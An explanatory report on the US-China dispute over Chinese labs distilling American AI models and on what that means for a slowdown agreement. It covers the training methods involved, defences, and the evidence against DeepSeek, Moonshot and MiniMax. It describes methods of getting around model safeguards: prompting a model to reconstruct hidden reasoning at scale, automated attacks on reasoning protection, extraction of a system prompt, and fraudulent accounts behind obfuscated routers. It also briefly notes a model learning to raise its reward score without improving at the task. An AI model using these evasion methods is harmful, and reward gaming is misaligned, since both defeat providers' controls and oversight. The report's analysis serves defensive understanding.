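# Chinese copying of American AI and what it means for an agreement to slow AI development

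## What is the dispute about?

In 2026 American AI companies and the US government accused Chinese developers of training their AI models on the answers of American models, often through accounts that broke the providers' rules. Separately, hackers and at least one employee have taken confidential know-how from American firms. Chinese officials reply that learning from another model's answers is normal industry practice. This commercial dispute has become part of the argument over whether the United States and China could agree to slow AI development, because the copying looks like evidence of how China would behave under such an agreement.

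### The companies and what they make

The most important American companies here are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and xAI also build large models. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs a podcast on AI, separates the Chinese technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok) from a handful of Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Two other start-ups, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, appear often in the American accusations. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

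Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China. OpenAI blocked access from there in July 2024, according to Meaghan Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*. AFP's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) lists ChatGPT among the products unavailable in China. Anthropic's terms had long excluded the country, but Chinese firms kept getting access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere, so in September 2025 Anthropic barred any business more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons: Chinese law can compel companies to share data with the intelligence services, and Chinese companies could use Claude to advance their own models.

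So a Chinese company breaks a rule just by using Claude, even if it never trains a model. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict all customers, wherever they are, from using their models' answers to build competing models. An American start-up, for example, may pay to use Claude but may not train a rival model on its answers without permission.

The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. In testimony to the US Senate in April 2026, Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, gave Gemini 3, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.7 and Grok 4 as examples. Newer models surpassed them within months.

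A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. For a leading model, the file is probably several terabytes, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Anyone who has the file can run the model, alter it and build on it without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into making it. Ordinary customers never receive the file. They send prompts to the company's servers and get answers back. Each prompt with its answer is called an exchange.

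Developers make a model in two phases, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a piece of text, using enormous datasets that include much of the public internet. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little skill at applying it. In post-training, the developer has the model imitate very good solutions to problems, then gives it hard problems and rewards it for solving them. Post-training usually costs less than pre-training, and it does much to make a model good at reasoning and writing code.

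Both phases need compute, the computing power that AI chips provide. People measure it in chips or in arithmetic operations. China is short of compute, largely because the United States restricts the sale of the best chips and the machines for making them. Estimates of the shortfall depend on what they include. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, cites a ratio of roughly 16 to 1 between the compute of the top American and Chinese developers, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. A broader comparison in the Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* puts China's computing power at a seventh of America's.

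Most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models as open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the weights, while most American frontier companies keep their weights private. A company cannot take back an open-weight release, because everyone who has downloaded the weights still has them. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has copied a capability from an American model, other Chinese developers can copy it from that developer's model without accessing an American server.

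### Four ways know-how crosses the Pacific

ChinaTalk uses the term "drafting" for everything a follower gains from having someone in front. The term comes from cycling, where a rider who tucks in behind the leader keeps pace with much less effort. It is useful for thinking about speed but less useful for thinking about blame, because it covers both reading a rival's blog post and stealing from the rival's servers. The term includes at least four different things.

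One practice in dispute is unauthorized distillation. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The technique is legitimate in itself, and Google uses it to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini ones. It becomes unauthorized when the teacher's owner forbids it. American officials prefer the term "adversarial distillation" and the companies say "distillation attack", but both terms are loaded. CNAS defines adversarial distillation partly by who benefits: the extraction has to serve a foreign adversary or a developer under an adversary's jurisdiction. A French start-up that used the same methods, including fake accounts, would fall outside the definition. Distillation is also more limited than the word "theft" tends to suggest. Toner told the Senate that it cannot give a developer the teacher itself, but it lets the developer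 speed up or skip some stages of building its own model.

Insiders and hackers can also steal trade secrets, valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. In AI these can be chip designs, training data or research ideas, and Toner notes that an important research idea can fit into a sentence or two on an internal messaging system. In 2023 an attacker, whom Toner does not identify, broke into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, of taking large volumes of confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips.

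Theft of weights deserves its own category because the thief gets the model itself, whereas a stolen secret only helps someone build one. Toner says this is why specialists broadly regard weights as the first thing a frontier company has to protect. American companies have spent heavily on protecting them, and CNAS worries about distillation partly because it bypasses these defences, since the distiller needs only the model's answers.

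Finally, Chinese companies learn from American AI lawfully, by reading American papers, downloading open models and hiring people who have worked at American companies. In 2023 a model from the Chinese start-up 01.AI reached the top of a ranking of open models, and it turned out to use technology from Llama, which Meta had released openly. The founder, Lee Kai-Fu, acknowledged this when asked. According to The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*, he called the use of open technology standard practice and credited the model's performance mainly to the company's own data and training. ChinaTalk adds another, perhaps important, example. American companies pay a premium for the newest training datasets and practice environments, but the vendors often sell the same products more widely and far more cheaply some months later, so a company that is willing to wait can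 save money.

The parties do not disagree about all four in the same way.

The dispute over distillation is mostly about whether it is wrong. Hardly anyone doubts that Chinese developers have trained models on the answers of American ones, because some of them have described doing it in their own papers. Reuters found examples when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, in a report that NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique rather than denying it. China's commerce ministry gave the same defence in September, after the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese labs of extracting data systematically. A related complaint, on a page from Fudan University in Shanghai, is that Washington is stretching an older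 story about stolen intellectual property to cover distillation.

Americans differ on which kinds of distillation are acceptable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, has praised "legitimate" distillation and condemned only the large-scale, covert kind. American technology companies, including OpenAI, went further in defending distillation in a joint letter that asked policymakers not to confuse it with unlawful misappropriation, according to CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute*.

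Some facts about distillation do remain in dispute, and they are narrower than the headline charge:

- Whether particular models are copies. The White House says Moonshot used distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. The companies behind the joint letter rejected the charge that Moonshot's model, Kimi, rests on stolen material.
- Whether Beijing is involved. The American agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. The government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models.
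- How much it helps. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Neither government defends the theft of secrets or weights, so the remaining dispute is about who took what, and on whose behalf. According to the American account, Chinese officials in Chengdu said they were open to acting where conduct amounted to intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitment. Hardly anyone disputes that lawful learning happens or that it is acceptable, and people argue only about how much of China's progress it explains.

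### What a slowdown agreement would ask of each state

A slowdown agreement would be a commitment between states to limit how fast, or how far, they let AI capabilities advance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the version that set off the current debate in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). By "pacing" he means that companies would keep training models rather than halt, but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. First, AI companies would bring in evaluators on roughly the same terms as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. In a television interview, Amodei described the long-term aim as a "speed limit" and said it would probably be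 very hard to achieve.

People mean different things by an AI slowdown, and ChinaTalk distinguishes two main forms. In one, governments restrict what goes into AI development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. Amodei (2026) leans toward this form in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which asks Congress for speed limits that would prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of building their successors. In the other, companies develop models as fast as before but spend longer testing each one for safety before releasing it to the public. ChinaTalk does not call this pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies.

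Under the first form, each government would have to restrict its own companies and let the other side check that it had. The same promise would affect the two countries differently because American companies are ahead. By holding them back, the United States would put their lead at some risk, meaning the months by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. China would be holding back companies that are still trying to catch up, and might fairly ask whether it was agreeing to stay in second place.

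Amodei's own terms do little to ease that suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to come with continued limits on chip sales to China, better protection against model theft and measures against unauthorized distillation. China's state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes a social media account linked to Chinese state media as saying that the United States should first show that safety rules bind American companies just as effectively.

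Verifying compliance is the harder part of an agreement. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that holding back is rational for either country only if it has enough confidence that the other is held back too. In Wagman's view, this requires shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. Amodei has proposed verification within a company by evaluators similar to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. There is much less to build on for verification between the two countries. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI, but Chinese and American experts expect independent verification to take longer to establish than the first, narrower steps.

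### Two opposite conclusions

Some people conclude from the copying that China would cheat on an agreement to slow AI development. They argue that Chinese companies disguised who they were to get around rules they knew about, and that the Chinese government, if the American agencies are right, probably knew and let it happen. In their view, China would have far more to gain from breaking a slowdown agreement than it did from breaking those rules, so America would lose its lead if it kept its word.

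The best-known advocate of the wider position is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks says that China has already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could check its compliance: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". If America paused, he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, China would "race ahead". Sacks did not base either remark on distillation, but the accusation of copying considerably strengthens the argument. According to the Hindustan Times article, hopes for an AI deal faded on the day the FBI and the NSA made that accusation.

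The other conclusion drawn from the same copying is that China depends on America, and so would slow down with it. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about half a year. The argument is that with so much less compute they should trail by much more, and that having American labs to follow narrows the gap. 80,000 Hours writes: "China is keeping up. But it couldn't do that without American help." Anthropic credits Chinese labs with "world-class talent" but also says they have stayed close through loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation.

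ChinaTalk supposes, as an example, that distillation and the other benefits of following are worth six months of progress to Chinese developers. If American companies hold back their new models for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between them may hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with an American lead than many people think, and that the United States could regulate its own companies even without an agreement with China.

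The two conclusions can both be true. The first is about what China would be willing to do and the second is about what it would be able to do, and a country might break an agreement without gaining much. But they have opposite implications for whether America can safely slow down. Neither is much of an argument for a treaty, because China would not keep one if the first is right, and America might not need one if the second is.

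## How does one AI model learn from another's answers?

Distillation began as a way to make AI models cheaper to run. Developers in the mid-2010s knew they could improve almost any system by training many models and averaging their predictions, but such an ensemble was often too slow and expensive to offer to many users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google showed how to transfer most of what an ensemble or a very large model had learned to a single small model. They built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and gave the technique its name.

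Their method uses the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers as well as to the right one. An image classifier gives a probability to every label it knows. For a picture of a BMW, it may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the one it gives "carrot". Those ratios contain much of what the teacher has learned about which things resemble each other, information that the plain label "BMW" leaves out.

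### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model does something similar with text. It writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and at each step it computes a score, z, for every candidate token. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, so that unlikely candidates count for more.

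Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the only candidates for the next word are "mat", "sofa" and "moon". The teacher's scores for them are 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At a temperature of 2, they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, which makes it much easier to see that the teacher scores "sofa" above "moon".

Now take a student whose scores are 4, 0 and 2. It agrees with the teacher about "mat" but has the other two the wrong way round. An ordinary label, which says only that the right word is "mat", cannot reveal the mistake. The usual loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right word. That comes to 0.14 for the student and 0.14 for the teacher. Distillation compares all the probabilities instead. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, both at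 the same temperature, the loss is:

L(soft) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

At a temperature of 2, this student's loss is 0.99. The lowest possible loss is 0.83, which the student would reach only by matching the teacher exactly. The slope of the loss for each score is (qᵢ − pᵢ) / T, which here is −0.08 for "sofa", +0.08 for "moon" and zero for "mat". A training step therefore raises the student's score for "sofa", lowers its score for "moon" and leaves its score for "mat" unchanged.

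When the developer also knows the correct answers, the two losses can work together:

L = T² · L(soft) + λ · L(label)

Here λ is a weight, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when it was small. The slopes of the soft loss shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T², so the factor T² keeps the balance between the two parts roughly the same when the temperature changes.

The method worked well on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors on the test set when it trained alone and 74 when it also matched the probabilities of a larger network, which itself made 67. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the larger network gave to "3" for other digits.

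### What a customer can do with text alone

The original method needs the teacher's probabilities for all the candidates at every step, but customers of Claude or ChatGPT see only the text. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert says in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in the technical sense is therefore impossible through the access these companies sell. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* for the legal publication Lawfare, found no evidence that distillers were getting the probabilities.

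A customer could partly make up for this by asking the same question many times. In a hundred answers, the cat would sit on the mat about 87 times, on the sofa about 12 times and on the moon once or twice. But estimating the probabilities for one word this way takes a hundred requests, and a long answer has thousands of words. Most of what people now call distillation is simply training on text that a stronger model wrote.

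The most direct way is to collect prompts and the teacher's answers, then fine-tune the student on them. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on chosen examples. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the student's loss is:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The student is given the prompt and the answer so far, and the loss is high if it gave a low probability to the token that the teacher wrote next. The developer adds up this loss over all the examples and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. This is the ordinary label loss, with the teacher supplying the labels. If the teacher wrote "mat", that example doesn't show the student what probabilities the teacher gave to "sofa" and "moon". Over a very large number of answers, the average loss approaches the soft loss at a temperature of 1, so the customer gets a much noisier version of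 the training signal that the teacher's probabilities would provide.

These datasets are large. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an openly published American model that Lambert worked on, came to 20 billion tokens. CNAS cites an estimate of 6.4 billion for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Besides having strong models write answers, developers use them to remove duplicates, errors and faulty reasoning from existing data. Interconnects describes most distillation as fairly benign work of this sort.

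A student model can learn more from a reasoning trace than from an answer alone. The objective stays the same, but y now includes the working as well as the result. If the answer to a maths problem is a single number, it gives the student almost nothing to imitate, whereas the trace may contain thousands of tokens showing how to reach it. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic considers transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data a distiller can get. American providers usually hide the full trace and show a summary, but a customer can still ask a model to write out the reasoning behind an existing answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude to do this at scale. A customer can also supply some reasoning and ask the model to criticise and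 improve it. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American AI companies, lists these requests for criticism among the methods of distillation and notes that they also have innocent uses.

The teacher can also act as a grader. In reinforcement learning the student attempts a problem, gets a reward for a good attempt, and becomes more likely to do the same again. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the version that DeepSeek used. The model answers a question 16 times, each answer receives a reward r, and the training compares each answer with the rest of the group:

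Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, then A is about +1.7 for the right answers and −0.6 for the wrong ones. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers first is useful partly because a student that can already solve some of the hard problems will produce some right answers to learn from.

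A short computer program can check a sum, so grading arithmetic doesn't require a teacher model. Other tasks can only be judged by a very capable model. CNAS gives the example of converting an entire codebase to another programming language without losing any of its interconnected features. But Guo and colleagues found that if they trained for too long against a model's preferences, their own model could learn to raise its score without getting better at the task.

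Interconnects notes that the student model has to generate its own attempts during reinforcement learning, and that generating them takes most of the computing. A company short of chips can save a lot of computing by having an American model write its training data, because that work runs on American servers, but it saves much less during reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning requires problems for the student model to practise on, and the teacher model can write those too. Anthropic says that some customers collect Claude's answers for direct training, while others have Claude generate tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning. In the second case, the student may never be trained on Claude's solutions to those tasks.

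Finally, a customer can record what an agent does. An agent is a model that does a job by taking actions, such as opening files, editing code and running tests. The record of those actions and their results shows how a strong model approaches a long task, including how it recovers from mistakes. A developer can fine-tune a model on these records just as it can on written answers.

### DeepSeek's experiment

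When DeepSeek released R1, it also tested the value of distilling the model. Guo and colleagues used R1 to produce about 800,000 samples and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. They did not apply reinforcement learning to the smaller models afterwards, although they expected that it would improve them substantially.

For comparison, they also gave a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science, instead of showing it R1's answers. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a single try. The mathematics problems come from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. The sizes are in billions of parameters.

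| Model | Contest mathematics | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 1.5, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8, distilled | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14, distilled | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
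| Llama 70, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

All of these models are weak by the standards of late 2026, but this is still the clearest public comparison from a Chinese developer. At 32 billion parameters, the distilled model beat the one trained directly with reinforcement learning on every test, by 26 percentage points in mathematics and 17 in programming. Guo and colleagues concluded that a small model trained with reinforcement learning alone needs enormous computing power and may still do worse than a distilled one. They added that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

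The 26 points are a poor estimate of what a Chinese company gains by distilling Claude. DeepSeek owned the teacher and had all of its reasoning, which a customer does not get. The students were far smaller than the teacher, while the leading Chinese companies are trying to improve large models that have already had strong reinforcement learning. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training R1, though avoiding such a cost is the reason a company would use someone else's teacher.

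### How much do the hidden traces add?

Two newer studies tested what a student loses when the teacher's reasoning is hidden. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an internal study in which students started from the same pretrained model. Some learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces, while others learned only from what a customer normally sees, which is the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and tool use. The training tasks were in coding and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

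After fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better. After further training, it stayed ahead only when both students could use the most computing power that OpenAI tested. With less, the other student did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the further training as reinforcement learning and the computing power as what the models could use to answer. OpenAI takes the results to suggest that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The results seem to support this only partly, because much of the advantage disappeared after the kind of training that any serious developer would do anyway.

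Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They trained students on approximate reasoning, using data that customers can easily obtain from closed models, and then applied reinforcement learning. The students' reasoning improved about as much as it would have after a more sophisticated attack that recovered the full hidden traces. This suggests that a student needs only a reasonable approximation of the teacher's reasoning to start with, because it can learn much of the rest through reinforcement learning.

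### What does not carry over

Distillation gives a student the skills that the developer asked the teacher about, and the results can be very uneven. DeepSeek's smallest student, with only 1.5 billion parameters, solved three times as many contest mathematics problems as GPT-4o, but about half as many programming problems, and it did much worse in science. Interconnects calls the benefits of distillation "jagged" because a developer with no training programme of its own for a skill can gain a lot quickly, while gains elsewhere are small. Researchers have also seen many cases where a particular teacher's answers made the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, so turning millions of answers into a better model takes research.

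China's leading models may show the same unevenness. CNAS observes that they come closer to American models on tests of science and software engineering than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. This pattern is consistent with distillation, because technical skills may be easier to extract, but it is equally consistent with Chinese developers putting their limited compute into skills that customers will pay for. To determine which explanation is right, an analyst would have to train the same model with and without the American data, and nobody outside the companies has the model or the data.

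How well a student performs also depends on its base model. In DeepSeek's experiment, the Qwen students improved steadily with size, but the Llama student with 70 billion parameters did slightly worse in mathematics than the Qwen student with 32 billion, after learning from the same teacher. The results of reinforcement learning depend on the base model too. Guo and colleagues got no meaningful improvement in mathematics from it in their early trials on two small models, but large improvements with models of 32 billion parameters and more. So distillation cannot replace the expensive first phase of training, and a company with a poor base model will get less out of the same American answers than a company with a good one.

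With good data and fast work, a student model can overtake its teacher. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of Sonnet's lead to good distillation from Opus inside the company. But he thinks Chinese models are unlikely to pass the best American ones this way.

American companies worry most that the student won't learn the teacher's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn little, if anything, from their teachers' safety training. OpenAI gives a reason to expect this. Its models help many customers with ordinary coding and defensive security work, and a student trained on those harmless answers may acquire skills that are also useful for attacking systems. Few of the answers would be refusals, so the student would have little chance to learn when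 to refuse.

Some safeguards cannot carry over because they are not part of the model. DeepSeek's online service screens conversations for suspicious keywords and sends flagged ones to a second model for review. On the company's internal safety test, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of questions without this screening and 8.5% with it. Anyone who trains on R1's answers or downloads R1 does not get the screening and has to rebuild it.

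How much safety behaviour a student model inherits is less certain than the companies suggest. Sokhansanj lists this among the questions the US government should study before adopting stronger measures. Distillation also does not stop a developer from adding its own safeguards. DeepSeek, for example, used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe to train a separate model, which then scored R1's answers for safety during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) puts the complaint more carefully, saying that companies have in practice released distilled models without safeguards in proportion to their abilities. That criticism concerns what the developers chose to do after distillation, and it would apply equally to a model they had built entirely themselves.

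### Defences and how well they work

The main defence is to protect the model's reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning traces and use classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests, to block attempts to extract them. According to The Tribune, Anthropic also controls how reasoning data moves between accounts and restricts persistent abusers with bans, usage limits and charges for blocked requests.

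Anthropic said in October 2026 that early evidence showed distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company describing the same cut as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted. This is also evidence that distillers had been obtaining large amounts of hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj, writing in July, had seen no sign that they were obtaining full traces.

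OpenAI ran automated attacks on its own models and counted how often the attacks recovered hidden reasoning. Attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, Asianet Newsable reports.

These are large reductions, but each company was testing its own defences, and neither figure shows how much less a student would learn. A 90% cut might still leave plenty to train on. A distiller who had been collecting eight million traces would still get 800,000, as many samples as DeepSeek used for its six students. Javaheri and colleagues add that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, but an attacker can keep training, and some defences that look effective at that point fail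 after reinforcement learning. They think any defence that reveals enough information to reconstruct approximate reasoning is probably ineffective, and that defences that analyse whole batches of requests together could do better.

The companies don't expect their protections to work forever. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic does not know how long its protections will hold against new techniques. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, but some honest customers now pay for requests that produced no answer, and several developers have had to change their software. The company has also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

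A second approach is to detect customers who are distilling. A single request for careful data analysis seems innocent and usually is, so Anthropic looks for very large numbers of similar requests, across many accounts, that concentrate on whatever would be most useful for training a model. It shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, because each sees only the traffic on its own systems. Detection is hard because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, the same prompts also serve legitimate purposes. For example, a company testing its own product may well ask Claude to grade thousands of answers.

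Providers can also make the answers less useful to train on. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarises advice that three American security agencies gave in September 2026. A provider that suspects distillation might vary its answers, limit their depth of reasoning, make their style inconsistent or quietly switch the customer to a weaker model. It might also add controlled noise to the answers, though too much noise makes a model less accurate for everyone. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's answers. Otherwise, an evaluator whose unusual traffic looked suspicious could end up testing a weaker model than the public uses.

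### Why coding agents stay exposed

ChinaTalk points out that hiding a model's reasoning works best when the reasoning is the only thing worth copying, as with a maths problem whose answer is one number. A coding agent's actions and finished code are also worth copying, and no provider can hide these and still sell a working agent. When a developer uses Claude to write software, the tools that edit files and run tests are mostly on the developer's own machine, so Claude has to send its instructions there. The developer sees every action and receives the finished code.

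Code is also easy to check. A Chinese developer can run the tests, fine-tune its own model on the attempts that passed, and then continue with reinforcement learning on similar tasks. It doesn't need the hidden reasoning for any of this. This may be why the student without the exact traces did so well in OpenAI's study, since it had seen how the teacher used tools and was mostly learning to code.

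Closing this route would probably require restricting who can use the models. ChinaTalk doubts that the new defences will be enough without drastic limits on access. Interconnects notes that a company could keep its best models inside its own products and stop selling access to outside developers, but expects no leading company to take that commercial risk.

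## What is the evidence that Chinese companies trained on American models?

Most of the evidence comes from American companies' records of who used their models, and outsiders cannot inspect those records. The main exception is a large number of papers and other documents that Chinese researchers, companies and officials wrote. Very little of the evidence shows how much any particular Chinese model gained from training on American models.

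### The first suspicions about DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 caused a shock in January 2025, largely because it seemed cheap. DeepSeek said training cost about $5.6 million, while OpenAI had spent more than $100 million on GPT-4. The chipmaker Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value in a day. The same month, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have used OpenAI's data without permission to train a rival model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

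Outsiders had little evidence to work with. Researchers at the security company Wallarm tricked DeepSeek's service into revealing its hidden instructions, and thought the model "may have received transferred knowledge from OpenAI models", according to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*. A model can pick up such traces without deliberate copying, because the internet contains a lot of text that ChatGPT wrote. In their paper on R1, Guo and colleagues say that the base model learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, that many of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, and that they did not add such answers on purpose at that stage. If that is right, signs of ChatGPT in a DeepSeek model are very weak evidence that the company deliberately trained on OpenAI's models.

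Yusuf Mahmood told the House of Representatives' China committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek carried out the first widely publicised distillation attack to create R1, and that it had described in a paper how it used external data to improve the model. But "external data" can mean many things besides an American model's answers.

### OpenAI and Google in February 2026

OpenAI made a more specific accusation a year later, in a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026. It said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, including "obfuscated third-party routers" that hid where requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically for distillation. According to Reuters' account in The News, neither DeepSeek nor its parent company, High-Flyer, immediately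 responded. Bloomberg reported in the Taipei Times (2026) that OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1 came out, and believed that DeepSeek was now using the answers to train R1's successor.

This is stronger evidence than the suspicions of 2025 because it concerns identifiable people and a program with an obvious purpose. It still depends on OpenAI's claim about who owned the accounts, and the program doesn't show how many answers DeepSeek collected or what it did with them.

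Google published a report on distillation the same day, and people often cite it as part of the case against China. The report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The prompts told Gemini to think in the user's language and covered a wide range of tasks, so Google inferred that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

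Google's report blamed private companies and researchers around the world for the distillation, without saying that they were Chinese. Google was willing to name Chinese actors, since the same report names several Chinese hacking groups that misused Gemini. Yet Mahmood cited this report when listing Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms of distillation. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) cautions more generally that the report is a self-assessment in which Google is both the victim and the hero.

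### Anthropic names three start-ups

Anthropic published the first detailed figures for named Chinese companies on 23 February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, generated about 150,000, less than 1% of the total.

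Anthropic said it had high confidence in each attribution. It relied on network addresses, on metadata (the information that accompanies a request, apart from its content), on signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, on other companies that had seen the same actors on their own systems. The details differ from one company to the next:

- **DeepSeek.** Anthropic traced the accounts to specific researchers. The accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Some of the prompts asked for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which few developers outside China would have much use for.
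- **Moonshot.** The metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation.
- **MiniMax.** The timing fitted MiniMax's published product plans. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and when Anthropic brought out a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

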